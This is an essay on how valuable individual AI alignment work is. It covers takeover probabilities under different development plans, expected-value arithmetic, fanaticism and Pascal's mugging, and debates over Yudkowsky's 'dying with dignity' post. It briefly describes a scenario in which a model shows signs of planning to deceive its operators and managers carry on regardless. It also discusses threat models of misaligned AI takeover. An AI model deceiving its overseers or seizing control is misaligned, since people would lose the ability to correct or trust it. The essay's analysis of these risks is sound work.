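| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% | 17.1 |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% | 15.0 |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The team also describes Plan S, an indefinite halt like the one MIRI wants. They think it might be better than Plan A, but expect it would probably collapse within a decade or so, after a period with less progress on alignment. They see a similar weakness in Plan A, with roughly even odds that its agreement would dissolve or badly degrade before 2040.

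On these estimates, every plan is on the steep part of the curve, so one more bit is worth about the same in each. The plans differ much more in how likely they are and in how many people would be working on safety. All five authors who gave estimates think Plan D is the most likely. AI 2040 assumes about 200 researcher-years of safety work under Plan D, against a million under Plan A. If each doubling of research adds the same number of bits, one more researcher-year adds about 5,000 times as many bits under Plan D. This is a strong argument for preparing for the race, if the racing companies would use the results.

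The main alternative is to make a better plan more likely. By Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 0.47 points. If Plan D has a 30% chance of happening, technical work aimed at it would have to add about 0.12 bits to achieve as much. Nobody knows which is easier for a given person. For someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, though, the comparison strongly favors making a halt more likely. If the chance of survival is 0.1% in a race and 50% after a halt, moving one point of probability from the race to the halt raises the chance of survival by about 0.5 points. A full bit of technical progress would add only a fifth as much, even if the race were certain to happen. These numbers support MIRI's switch from research to policy.

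### When the authors of a plan disagree

Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, disagree so much about the risk within each plan that the curve implies different priorities for each of them. Greenblatt puts the chance of a misaligned takeover at about 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D, while Kokotajlo puts it at roughly 70% and 90%. The definitions behind these figures may differ slightly between the plans.

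For Greenblatt, one more bit adds 8.9 percentage points under Plan C and 16 under Plan D, so his effort achieves more in the worse scenario. For Kokotajlo, it adds 16.2 points under Plan C and 8.2 under Plan D. Both give Plan D about a 30% chance of happening, while estimates for Plan C range from 10% to 20%. Weighting the gains by these probabilities strengthens Greenblatt's case for preparing for Plan D and nearly eliminates Kokotajlo's preference for Plan C.

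Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have also drafted a roadmap of where they think effort would be useful under Plan C. It imagines a responsible company one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. They think the company should keep improving its AI until it is capable enough to take over safety research, then stop and use most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy enough for that work. Pausing later makes each month of the pause more productive, because better AI does more of the research. A company with a larger lead could add an earlier pause.

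The company should also use AI to gain more time, for example by designing better ways to verify an international agreement, which would make Plans A and B more likely. According to the draft, takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company does all this. That fits Larsen's own estimate of about 70% much better than Greenblatt's 20%.

Some people think planners still pay too little attention to the bad scenarios. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, worried that much safety planning assumes a responsible company with a large lead. He asked what ten worried employees with little money or influence could do at a careless company in a hurry. He thought ten would be far better than none, and that people outside should prepare safety measures for them that need few resources. This is consistent with the advice to avoid hopeless scenarios, because a scenario with very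 little political will can still be winnable. Plan D is close to the middle of the curve on Greenblatt's figures.

A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* pointed out that the choice of scenario depends on more than how likely it is. Alignment plans vary enormously in how useful they could be, so a person's best option may be a plan that helps in only a minority of futures. Another commenter said that for years they had watched people neglect the possibility of AGI arriving between 2026 and 2028 because it was hard to think of plans for it.

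## Weighing a small chance against enormous stakes

Choosing the right scenario can multiply what one person achieves, but on almost every estimate, the chance that one person's work prevents a catastrophe is still very small. If a career averts ten microdooms, there is roughly a 99.999% chance that it won't decide whether a catastrophe happens. Anyone considering such a career has to ask how much is at stake, and whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number and act on the result.

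### Counting only people alive now

Ten microdooms correspond to 80,000 expected lives among the 8 billion people alive today (0.00001 × 8 billion). GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life, and Thorstad (2023) uses the same benchmark in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. At that price, saving 80,000 people would cost $400 million.

The estimate of 80,000 lives should be lower, for two reasons. First, an existential catastrophe might leave survivors, and Greenblatt guesses that about half of all people would die in an AI takeover. Second, bed nets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. Halving the figure for each reason leaves 20,000 lives, still far more than most people could save through donations.

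Hazem's deliberately sceptical inputs give about 0.02 microdooms, or 160 lives before any reductions, which is as many as $800,000 worth of bed nets would save. So a person can think alignment work is worthwhile without caring about the distant future, but they have to trust an estimate whose main inputs nobody has measured.

### What a society should pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones also leaves future generations out of his main calculation. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a statistical life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes at some point in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income a year to remove it could be reasonable. For comparison, Americans gave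 up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

Spending may not remove the risk, though, so Jones built a model that allows for this. One agent, who stands for the whole population, divides income between consumption c and safety x. After a period of T years, a single risk of extinction either happens or doesn't. The agent chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

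Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) is the risk that remains after spending x, V is the value of life afterwards and β is a discount for having to wait. The risk falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0e^(−ax)

δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and a is how quickly money removes it. Jones's baseline has a 1% risk, half of it removable, and a period of ten years. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

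Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The risk varied between 0% and 2%, the removable share between 0% and 100%, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7% of GDP. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even 1% of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

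These percentages look too high. By Jones's own rule of thumb, lowering someone's risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000, or roughly 4% of GDP per head in each of ten years. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8%, apparently because it counts the benefits of ten years of safety spending but the cost of only one. If it counted the cost of all ten, optimal spending at the baseline inputs would be zero, and spending would be worthwhile only if the risk exceeded about 2.4%. At a risk of 10%, with the other inputs unchanged, the corrected model gives 15.8%, the same figure Jones gets for a risk of 1%.

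The case for large public spending therefore depends on the size of the risk more than Jones suggests. It holds for someone who accepts the 10% median from the latest survey of AI researchers, at least if most of that 10% is a risk of extinction, but not for someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% and counts only people alive now.

Even where the argument works, it supports spending by a society and doesn't settle what one person should do. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a career that averts ten microdooms lowers each person's chance of dying by one in 100,000. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $100 to the researcher, so nobody would choose the career for their own safety. But it is also worth $100 to every other American, or about $34 billion in total. When a benefit is spread this thinly, people acting separately provide too little of it, which is a standard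 reason for governments to pay. Jones sees a similar problem among AI companies, each of which may reason that it might as well race because its rivals will anyway.

A government can also fund hundreds of projects by taxing everybody a little, whereas a researcher has only one career and makes the whole sacrifice alone. Before using Jones's argument to choose a job, the researcher would need to know how much their own work adds and how that compares with paying someone else to do it.

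### Adding future people

The stakes look far larger once we count future people. In 2013, Bostrom gave the example of a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes about 10^16 future lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. A reduction of ten microdooms is a thousand times as large and would save 100 billion.

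Bostrom multiplies as if averting a catastrophe now would secure the whole billion years, but people would have to survive every later century too. Thorstad points out that for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million. Many people who work on existential risk put this century's risk at 15–20%.

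In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what reducing the risk is worth if the danger never goes away. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

W = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

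Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it yields v for this century plus W for everything after it, and v + v(1 − r)/r comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

The r cancels out because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but less of a future to save, and the two effects balance exactly. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Someone who thinks every century is extremely dangerous therefore has no more reason to work on the problem than someone who thinks every century is fairly safe.

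Microdooms measure reductions in percentage points rather than as fractions of the risk, so a given number of them is worth less when the risk is higher. If v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century, lowering the risk by f points gains fv/r. If r is 20%, ten microdooms are worth 0.00001 × v/0.2, or 0.00005 centuries. With about 10 billion lives in a century, that is 500,000 lives, so counting everyone who will ever live raises the original figure of 80,000 only about sixfold. If r is 0.1%, ten microdooms are worth 100 million lives.

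Thorstad tests whether other assumptions rescue the pessimist's argument. If each century is more valuable than the last, so that the hundredth is worth a hundred times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50 times the value of the first century when the risk per century is 0.2%, but only half its value when the risk is 20%. Even cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth, which is more than anyone knows how to achieve, would be worth only five-ninths of a century's value at a 20% risk.

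Removing one danger is also worth less when others remain. Thorstad reworked a well-known biosecurity estimate, which assumes that spending $250 billion lowers the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. One version put the cost at $18–50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad included a 20% risk per century from all causes, the cost rose to $7,100–20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. With a total risk of 1%, it hardly changed. Solving alignment would likewise be worth much less if an engineered virus were likely to kill everyone a century later.

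### If the danger is temporary

Most people who worry about AI don't think the danger will last forever. They think humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, often called the time of perils, and will be much safer if it gets through. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to a much lower level. If S is the value of the safe future that follows, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

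fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1)S

The first term is at most fv, so almost all the extra value comes from S. The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth if r is 20%. The figures in the one-century column come from the same formula, and the rest are Thorstad's.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
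|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

So the reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. The level of risk during that period also matters. If r is the risk per century and N is the number of dangerous centuries, the factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) is greatest when r is 1/N. If the danger lasts one century, a higher risk makes a given fractional cut more valuable. If it lasts ten, raising the risk beyond 10% makes the cut less valuable, because people who survive this century will probably die in one of the next nine.

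Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting safety to arrive soon. People may become wiser, but nobody has explained how they would become wise enough to cut the risk a thousandfold. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology also creates new dangers, and each country tends to leave shared problems to the others. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts all natural risks this century at one in 10,000, against one in six for existential risk as a whole. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a misaligned AI that had taken over the Earth.

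The most important reason in this debate is that aligned AI could end the danger, for example by detecting engineered viruses and stopping anyone from building a misaligned rival. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because it is too large for the paper to cover.

*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023), published by Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises that a strong version of the argument might need. For instance, aligned AI must be able to deal with every other existential risk, stay aligned indefinitely, and never come under the control of people who would misuse it. The future must also be good, including for any animals and digital minds in it. Bernard thinks it reasonable to give a low probability, perhaps below 1%, to all the premises being true together.

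Bernard calculates that 18 independent premises, each with a 50% chance of being true, would all be true with a probability of 0.00038%. At 75% each, the probability is 0.56%. Bernard offers these numbers as an illustration and warns against taking them seriously. At 90% each, the probability would be 15%. The premises also aren't independent, since an AI that could contain dangerous viruses could probably contain many other threats. The list is more useful for showing what has to go right than for estimating a probability.

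Even a small chance that the danger ends soon may be enough to give reducing today's risk a high expected value. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger ends within a century and the risk then falls to 0.01%. If that happens, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 200v (see the table), which contributes 2v to the expected value. In Thorstad's model with constant risk, the same cut is worth 0.1v, a twentieth as much. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* similarly argues that the expected value of reducing today's risk stays very large if there is even a small chance that future risk is close to zero.

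The arithmetic is right, but almost all of the value now comes from a possibility that the person thinks is 99% likely to be false. Bernard notes that anyone who relies on this argument has to be comfortable basing their decisions on small probabilities of huge value.

### Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness was reason enough to believe in God. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a version without infinite rewards, which he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the threatened death toll can be so large that even a tiny chance of the threat being real seems to outweigh the loss of five dollars.

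Bostrom turned this problem into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an ever larger reward in return, until Pascal calculates that the exchange is a good bet and hands the wallet over.

The case works as an argument against fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome beats any certain modest good:

1. If fanaticism is true, then for any chance above zero there is some finite prize large enough to justify giving up five dollars.
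2. Nobody can be completely certain that the stranger is lying.
3. The stranger can name a prize of any size.
4. So there is a promise that should persuade a fanatic to pay.
5. Paying would be absurd, so fanaticism is false.

The fourth step is open to doubt. A promise to help a trillion people is harder to believe than a promise to help ten, and if belief falls as fast as the promise grows, no promise is large enough to justify paying. Yudkowsky worried that belief may not fall that fast, because an astronomically large number can take only a few symbols to write down. A fanatic can also reply that there are better uses for five dollars, but on this view the best use would be whichever project has the most favourable combination of tiny probability and immense reward, and that project could be nearly as strange as the mugging.

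The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson instead rejects the last step. His *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) accepts that the view has uncomfortable consequences but argues that denying it has worse ones.

### The price of rejecting fanaticism

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives one argument for that position. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. This seems an excellent trade, since the reward is ten times as large and the chance is only 0.1% lower. The devil then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², then 1,000 years with a probability of 0.999³, and so on. Each trade looks as good as the one before. You make 50,000 trades and die that night, holding a ticket that had less than one chance in 10^21 of giving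 you 10^50,000 years.

Anyone who dislikes this ending has to object to at least one of three things. Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on the numbers in the story, so the same choice arises for every theory about the value of uncertain prospects.

- The theory can accept the final ticket. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and note that it is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
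- It can reject one of the trades. At some point, then, no increase in the reward, however large, would make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. They call this timidity.
- It can accept every trade and still hold that the first ticket is better than the last. This gives up transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B, and B to C, to prefer A to C as well.

The third option has an obvious problem. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, and the first to the last, would pay a little for each swap and end up with the ticket they started with. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside.

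Timidity looks more attractive. The most natural way to get it is to put a ceiling on value, since close to the ceiling even a tenfold reward isn't worth any extra risk. But a ceiling can make the right choice depend on events that nobody can affect. Suppose it applies to the total number of good lives in the universe. Good lives in ancient Egypt count towards that total and bring it closer to the ceiling, so whether to risk a project that might save a million people would depend partly on how many of those lives there were. It seems absurd that ancient Egypt should affect whether a health ministry buys vaccines. Wilkinson presses this objection, and Beckstead and Thomas make the general point about remote regions of space and time.

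Recklessness has other problems besides the mugging. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory requires us to prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to every guaranteed finite one. A person who followed such a theory would let speculation about heaven or infinite universes decide everything they did.

All three options are uncomfortable, and it would be odd to settle a career choice by picking one. But the paradox shows that ignoring a possibility because its probability is tiny is itself a controversial position, and most people who argue for it haven't considered its consequences.

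### Ignoring very small chances

Some philosophers defend that view anyway. Bradley Monton argued in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. He named the approach after Nicolaus Bernoulli, an eighteenth-century mathematician who suggested something similar. Under this rule, you would ignore the stranger's threat and keep your five dollars.

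Proposals differ widely on how small a chance must be before we can ignore it. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000. He took this to be roughly the chance that a healthy man in his fifties will die in the next 24 hours, which such a man doesn't worry about. Others would put the threshold many orders of magnitude lower. The choice matters here because a career that averts ten microdooms (a one in 100,000 chance of doom) falls below Buffon's threshold but far above a threshold of one in 10^30.

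Wherever the probability cutoff is set, a prize just above it can justify an enormous sacrifice, while the same prize with a probability just below it justifies none.

A rule of ignoring very small chances also gives different results depending on how finely people divide up the possibilities. A 1% chance that a factory explodes might consist of 20,000 different sequences of events, each with a one-in-two-million chance. Someone who ignored each sequence because it was so unlikely would conclude that the factory is perfectly safe. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has shown that versions of the rule with this kind of problem can recommend an option that is worse however things turn out. More careful versions avoid that, but leave people open to a series of trades that each look acceptable and together guarantee a loss.

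### Whether one career is a Pascalian bet

Critics of work on AI risk sometimes compare it to paying Pascal's mugger. On most estimates, the probability is too high for the comparison to hold. One in 100,000 is small, but people routinely act on smaller chances when they wear seat belts, and hardly anyone considers that fanatical. About 1.3 people die for every 100 million vehicle miles traveled in the United States, so a ten-mile trip carries a risk of death of roughly one in 8 million.

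Voting is a closer comparison, because the benefit goes mostly to other people. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Suppose the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $100 better off. The total benefit would be $30 billion, and a one-in-60-million chance of producing it would be worth $500, which easily justifies an hour in a queue. The same chance of preventing an existential catastrophe would be about 0.017 microdooms, close to the lowest estimates for a whole career in AI safety.

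Applying a probability cut-off to each voter separately gives a bizarre result. If everybody ignored chances below one in a million, every voter would conclude that their own vote was worthless and nobody would vote, even though the voters together determine the outcome with certainty.

Kosonen uses a similar case to argue that ignoring small chances doesn't undermine concern for the far future. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and many people can each try to stop it by making a small personal sacrifice. Say there are 100,000 people, each with an independent one-in-20,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99% if they all try, but if each applies Buffon's threshold, nobody tries and everyone dies.

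AI safety could have the same structure. If 2,000 researchers avert ten microdooms each, together they lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, a reduction no government would dismiss as Pascalian. But under a cut-off of one in 10,000, each researcher's contribution would be too small to count, and if they all stopped work for that reason, the reduction would be lost. The cut-off would also rule out almost any large project if someone divided it finely enough, since each hour of work would have a minute effect even in a field that was certain to succeed.

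A sensible cut-off for ignoring small probabilities has to apply to the combined chance that many similar actions make a difference, rather than to one person's contribution. By that test, voting and asteroid defence look worthwhile, but paying Pascal's mugger is still absurd. Even if a million people paid a million muggers, the combined chance that any of the promises was real would be negligible.

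The collective view is a reason not to round one person's effect down to zero, but it doesn't make that effect any bigger. If the other 1,999 researchers will work regardless, the next one still reduces the risk by about ten microdooms, not by two percentage points. If the others won't work, their hypothetical contributions don't reduce the risk.

An extreme pessimist may think that even the whole field could improve the chance of survival only slightly. Someone who puts survival at 0.1% and thinks the field could double it still believes that the work could add 1 in 1,000 to the chance of survival, which is much too large to ignore. But someone who thinks all the alignment research in the world could add only one in a trillion can justify the work only by accepting something close to fanaticism.

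The quality of the evidence probably matters more than the size of the number. Gelman and his colleagues could base their estimate on polls and past results. The mugger offers no evidence and chose the reward to make the calculation favor paying. Estimates for AI safety fall somewhere between these, since they depend on a guess about how much research lowers the risk. If that guess is badly wrong, the true figure could be a thousandth of a microdoom or even negative, and very large stakes make it tempting not to check the guess.

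### Disliking the thought of making no difference

A person can accept all this and still hate the idea of a 99.999% chance of achieving nothing. Many people prefer bed nets because the odds of helping somebody are much better.

This preference is easy to confuse with caution. People who are cautious about how the world turns out most want to avoid the worst outcomes, which gives them extra reason to guard against extinction, much as a cautious homeowner buys insurance that will probably never pay out. Those who are instead cautious about their own contribution fear that their life will make no difference, so they tend to choose the bed nets. A third kind of caution, the fear of doing harm, also counts against AI safety work if that work could easily backfire.

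In *On the Desire to Make a Difference*, Greaves, MacAskill, Mogensen and Thomas argued that combining a desire to make a difference with an aversion to risk can lead people to make choices that are worse for everyone they hope to help. Suppose 100,000 donors can each either save one life for certain or take a ticket in a lottery with 100,000 tickets, exactly one of which saves a million people. Each ticket saves ten lives in expectation but will almost certainly save nobody. The donors save 100,000 people if they all insist on being sure to make a difference, but they are certain to save a million if they all take a ticket, even though 99,999 of the tickets save nobody.

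The donors in this example know that one ticket will win, but alignment researchers don't know whether their lottery has a winning ticket. Some of their reluctance may therefore be reasonable doubt about whether the research can succeed, which belongs in the probability estimate. Any reluctance that remains after they allow for that doubt is about their own part in the outcome and doesn't change how many people they can expect to save.

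## Acting with dignity when failure is likely

Someone who decides that a tiny chance is worth a career still has to work every day for something they don't expect to happen. In his post of 1 April 2022 on dying with dignity, Yudkowsky tried to make that easier by asking people to aim at improving the odds of survival instead of at survival itself. Many of the more than 500 comments on LessWrong were about motivation, but some raised a more serious worry about what frightened people might do if they believed him.

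### The April 2022 post

Part of Yudkowsky's pessimism came from how he expected AI companies to behave. In his scenario, researchers look inside a model and find signs that it might be planning to deceive its operators. Their managers ask what to do, but nobody knows, because the researchers can spot a dangerous plan without knowing how to build a model that won't form one. The managers can't be sure the danger is real and have competitors close behind, so they carry on. Before long the warning sign disappears. He thought that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

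If Yudkowsky was right, people who work only for survival will probably not get what they are working for. They can still improve the odds, and he wanted them to treat that as the achievement. In his scenario, it is more dignified if the managers get a clear warning and ignore it than if nobody tries to produce one. He judged MIRI's failed research the same way. Alignment might have needed only one serious attempt, and he thought it would have been much sadder never to find out than to try and fail.

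Yudkowsky wanted people to keep fighting when he wrote of "dying with dignity", a phrase that usually means accepting death. He dismissed the usual reading by asking how giving up would raise the log odds of survival.

Yudkowsky also meant the new goal to protect people's judgement. A researcher who can work only while believing in success has a strong motive to ignore bad news. One who aims for a small improvement can lower their estimate of success when bad news comes and still have a reason to continue. He warned against counting on pleasant surprises, which he thinks are rarer than unpleasant ones.

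### Which parts were a joke

The date confused readers, and so did the ending, where Yudkowsky assured an imaginary questioner that the post was an April Fool's joke. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger explained that the only jokes were that answer and the title, which presented death with dignity as MIRI's new strategy. MIRI hadn't given up on reducing the risk, and it didn't require its staff to share Yudkowsky's estimate or use his phrase.

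Bensinger also said that the post's 0% chance wasn't literal. He took it to mean a chance too low to estimate accurately, and low enough that people could make a lot of progress without getting it above 10%. He would be shocked if Yudkowsky's real figure were one in a billion. The argument depends on the chance being above zero, because doubling a chance of zero achieves nothing.

Yudkowsky's remaining hope was for what he called a miracle. Bensinger explained that this meant a surprise, not necessarily a wildly improbable one, that makes the problem easier than pessimists expect. He suggested listing the more plausible surprises, working out what early evidence of each would look like, and building teams that could take advantage of them. For example, a group that already runs machine-learning experiments very well could move quickly if somebody found a promising alignment method.

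### Assuming a convenient world

Pessimism can lead to wishful thinking. Someone might admit that their plan works only if AI develops slowly, then argue that they may as well assume it will, because otherwise everyone will die anyway. Yudkowsky advised against this. He thought a lucky surprise was much more likely to come from somewhere unexpected than from the particular place where someone needed it, and that the people best able to use it would be those who had kept to the facts and still had resources and a good reputation.

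He also thought that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Suppose a plan needs AI to develop slowly, the leading company to cooperate, its rivals to wait, and the first alignment method anyone tries to work. If these are independent and each has a 20% chance, the chance that all four hold is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The planner may not have noticed that they are preparing for such an unlikely case, because they made the assumptions one at a time.

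The planner can reply with an argument from expected value. If two actions lead to the same result in some world, that world gives no reason to prefer either, so only worlds where the choice matters should affect it. This is correct, and good card players rely on it. A strategy article from Wizards of the Coast, publisher of the card game Magic: The Gathering, describes a player who will lose unless the next card is End Hostilities, which removes all creatures from the table. The player should act as if that card is coming, for example by keeping a creature safe in hand. If it doesn't come, the player would have lost either way.

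The argument works in the card game because being wrong costs nothing. Let q be the probability that an assumption is true, G the amount by which the plan raises the chance of survival if it is true, and H the amount by which the plan lowers that chance if it is false. The plan's overall effect is

qG − (1 − q)H

For the losing card player, H is zero, so any q above zero justifies the play. Outside the game, a failed plan can use up money, discredit its supporters or get in the way of something better. Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of working (q), and would raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points if it worked (G) and lower it by 1 point if it failed (H). Its expected gain is 0.5 points and its expected loss is 0.95, so overall it makes survival less likely.

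A plan can do more harm than good even if, as an extreme pessimist may argue, so little hope is left that H can't be as large as a whole percentage point. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, with 0.1 points coming from the route a person has in mind and 0.9 from routes nobody has thought of yet. A plan that doubles the chance from the first route but cuts the chance from the others by a fifth gains 0.1 points and loses 0.18, so the chance of survival falls to 0.92%.

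### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed and that people should try to raise the log odds of survival, but he proposed a different way of thinking about it, taken from the card game Magic. An out is a card or event that would let a losing player win, and playing to your outs means choosing the moves that win if one turns up.

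The Wizards of the Coast article gives a famous example from a professional tournament. Craig Jones was losing to Olivier Ruel when he drew a damage spell. The obvious move was to kill Ruel's best creature, which would have put off defeat for a few turns. Jones instead aimed the spell at Ruel himself, then drew another that dealt the last three points he needed to win.

Ladish thought he and Yudkowsky had the same strategy and differed only in mindset. He found "dying with dignity" depressing, and when he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives. He preferred the mindset of a card player who is far behind and knows they will probably lose, but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over.

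He didn't want people to rely entirely on one unlikely scheme. Much of the work would be looking for outs, such as new alignment methods, exceptionally talented researchers or policies that allow more time. He also distinguished between making a comfortable assumption and working on something that has to go right for people to survive. Suppose success needs three independent things, each with a 20% chance, so the overall chance is 0.8%. A researcher who raises one of them to 30% raises the overall chance to 1.2%, and can do so while believing that failure is almost certain. A researcher who assumed the other two were guaranteed would put the overall chance at 30%, and might reject a useful backup plan as unnecessary.

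The main objection is that people working on alignment don't know what their outs are, whereas Magic players know which cards are in their own deck. A commenter on LessWrong warned readers not to assume that an apparent out is real, or that they have thought of most of the outs. A person who thinks they have found the only way to win may destroy several other ways without noticing. Another commenter observed that one of the outs might be that the next few turns go less badly than expected, in which case a desperate gamble is worse than ordinary sensible play. Karnofsky's argument that luck and modest effort could be enough makes this possibility worth protecting.

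Some of the advice for card players would be dangerous elsewhere. Wizards of the Coast tells losing players who can't see a way to win to complicate the game, because confusion creates opportunities. One LessWrong commenter imagined a similar opportunity for humanity, in which a third world war turned out to be a great thing because both sides bombed each other's chip factories. A losing card player risks nothing by adding confusion, but a world war could kill enormous numbers of people. Another commenter replied that it would delay AI only briefly.

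### Whether dignity motivates people

Others rejected Yudkowsky's language more forcefully. The LessWrong user AI_WAIFU wrote that trying to help humanity die with dignity felt like giving up. AI_WAIFU expected to fight less hard for dignity than for a wonderful future, and thought Yudkowsky's post would probably make people gloomy and ineffective.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a more detailed case while granting that the odds were terrible. He imagined someone whose mother is starving inside a locked vault. This person is not a burglar and will probably fail to open the door in time. Turner argued that they should look for plans to get her out, because looking for dignified plans is a different and less effective search. He quoted an older essay in which Yudkowsky argued that someone who wants only to *try* to make a million dollars can spend their last dollar on a lottery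 ticket and be satisfied, while someone who actually wants the money has to keep looking for a better plan.

Vaniver, another LessWrong user, defended dignity as a practical aid to judgement. When two plans both seem to have no chance of preventing extinction, asking which is more likely to work doesn't help people choose. They may still be able to tell that one is more dignified, meaning saner and more serious about survival. Vaniver compared this to tidying a program when you don't know where the bugs are, which may not fix anything by itself but makes the bugs easier to find. He accepted that the defence fails if people's sense of dignity is no more sensitive than their sense of tiny probabilities.

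Nobody has tested whether it is. In Yudkowsky's own example, a warning that managers ignore may be "a better look on our tombstone", but it improves the chance of survival only if they might have listened. People who judged plans mainly by how they would look afterwards could put too much effort into noble gestures. Vaniver still seems right that Turner's question doesn't help much when the honest answer for every plan is "probably not".

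The evidence about motivation comes from people describing their own reactions, which differ. One commenter wrote that learning how little anyone knew about what to do had finally persuaded them to work on alignment. But an alignment researcher told Ladish that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had sapped their motivation. Bensinger suggested that people try different ways of thinking and keep whichever works for them, which is sensible as long as their estimate of the odds doesn't change with their mood.

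*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* separates the questions of what to believe, what to do, what to pay attention to and what to feel. Most of this dispute is about the last two. Turner thought people could feel strong and cheerful without believing the future was rosy. Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, similarly keeps questions of fact separate from the effects of believing the answers. He sometimes gets out of bed by picturing himself getting up, but he treats the picture as a plan rather than a forecast. He also says he avoids going mad by disliking drama, remembering that the end of the world isn't about him, and deciding to stay sane. He doubts many readers could copy these methods.

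### Honesty under pressure

Fear can also tempt people to lie. An imaginary questioner in the April 2022 post asks whether pessimists should exaggerate the remaining hope to keep everyone calm and raise money from supporters. Yudkowsky says no, largely for practical reasons. If good people lie whenever the stakes are high, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can't coordinate, even with one another. If an unexpected chance appeared and pessimists needed governments to act within a week, governments that had heard years of false reassurance from them would have little reason to believe them.

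Yudkowsky uses the same approach for more extreme acts. If someone robs a bank and gives the money to the poor, the obvious result is that the poor have more money. But the robber may also go to prison, disgrace the cause and make banking more expensive, and people with other causes may do the same. Yudkowsky counts all of these as consequences. He thinks that people who don't notice them without prompting should stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. He similarly opposes public displays of panic because they lead others to associate belief in the danger with a loss of self-control.

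Yudkowsky also argues that pessimists have especially little reason to break moral rules to save the world, writing, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure". A person who breaks a moral rule does wrong immediately, and if failure is nearly certain, they will almost certainly get nothing in return.

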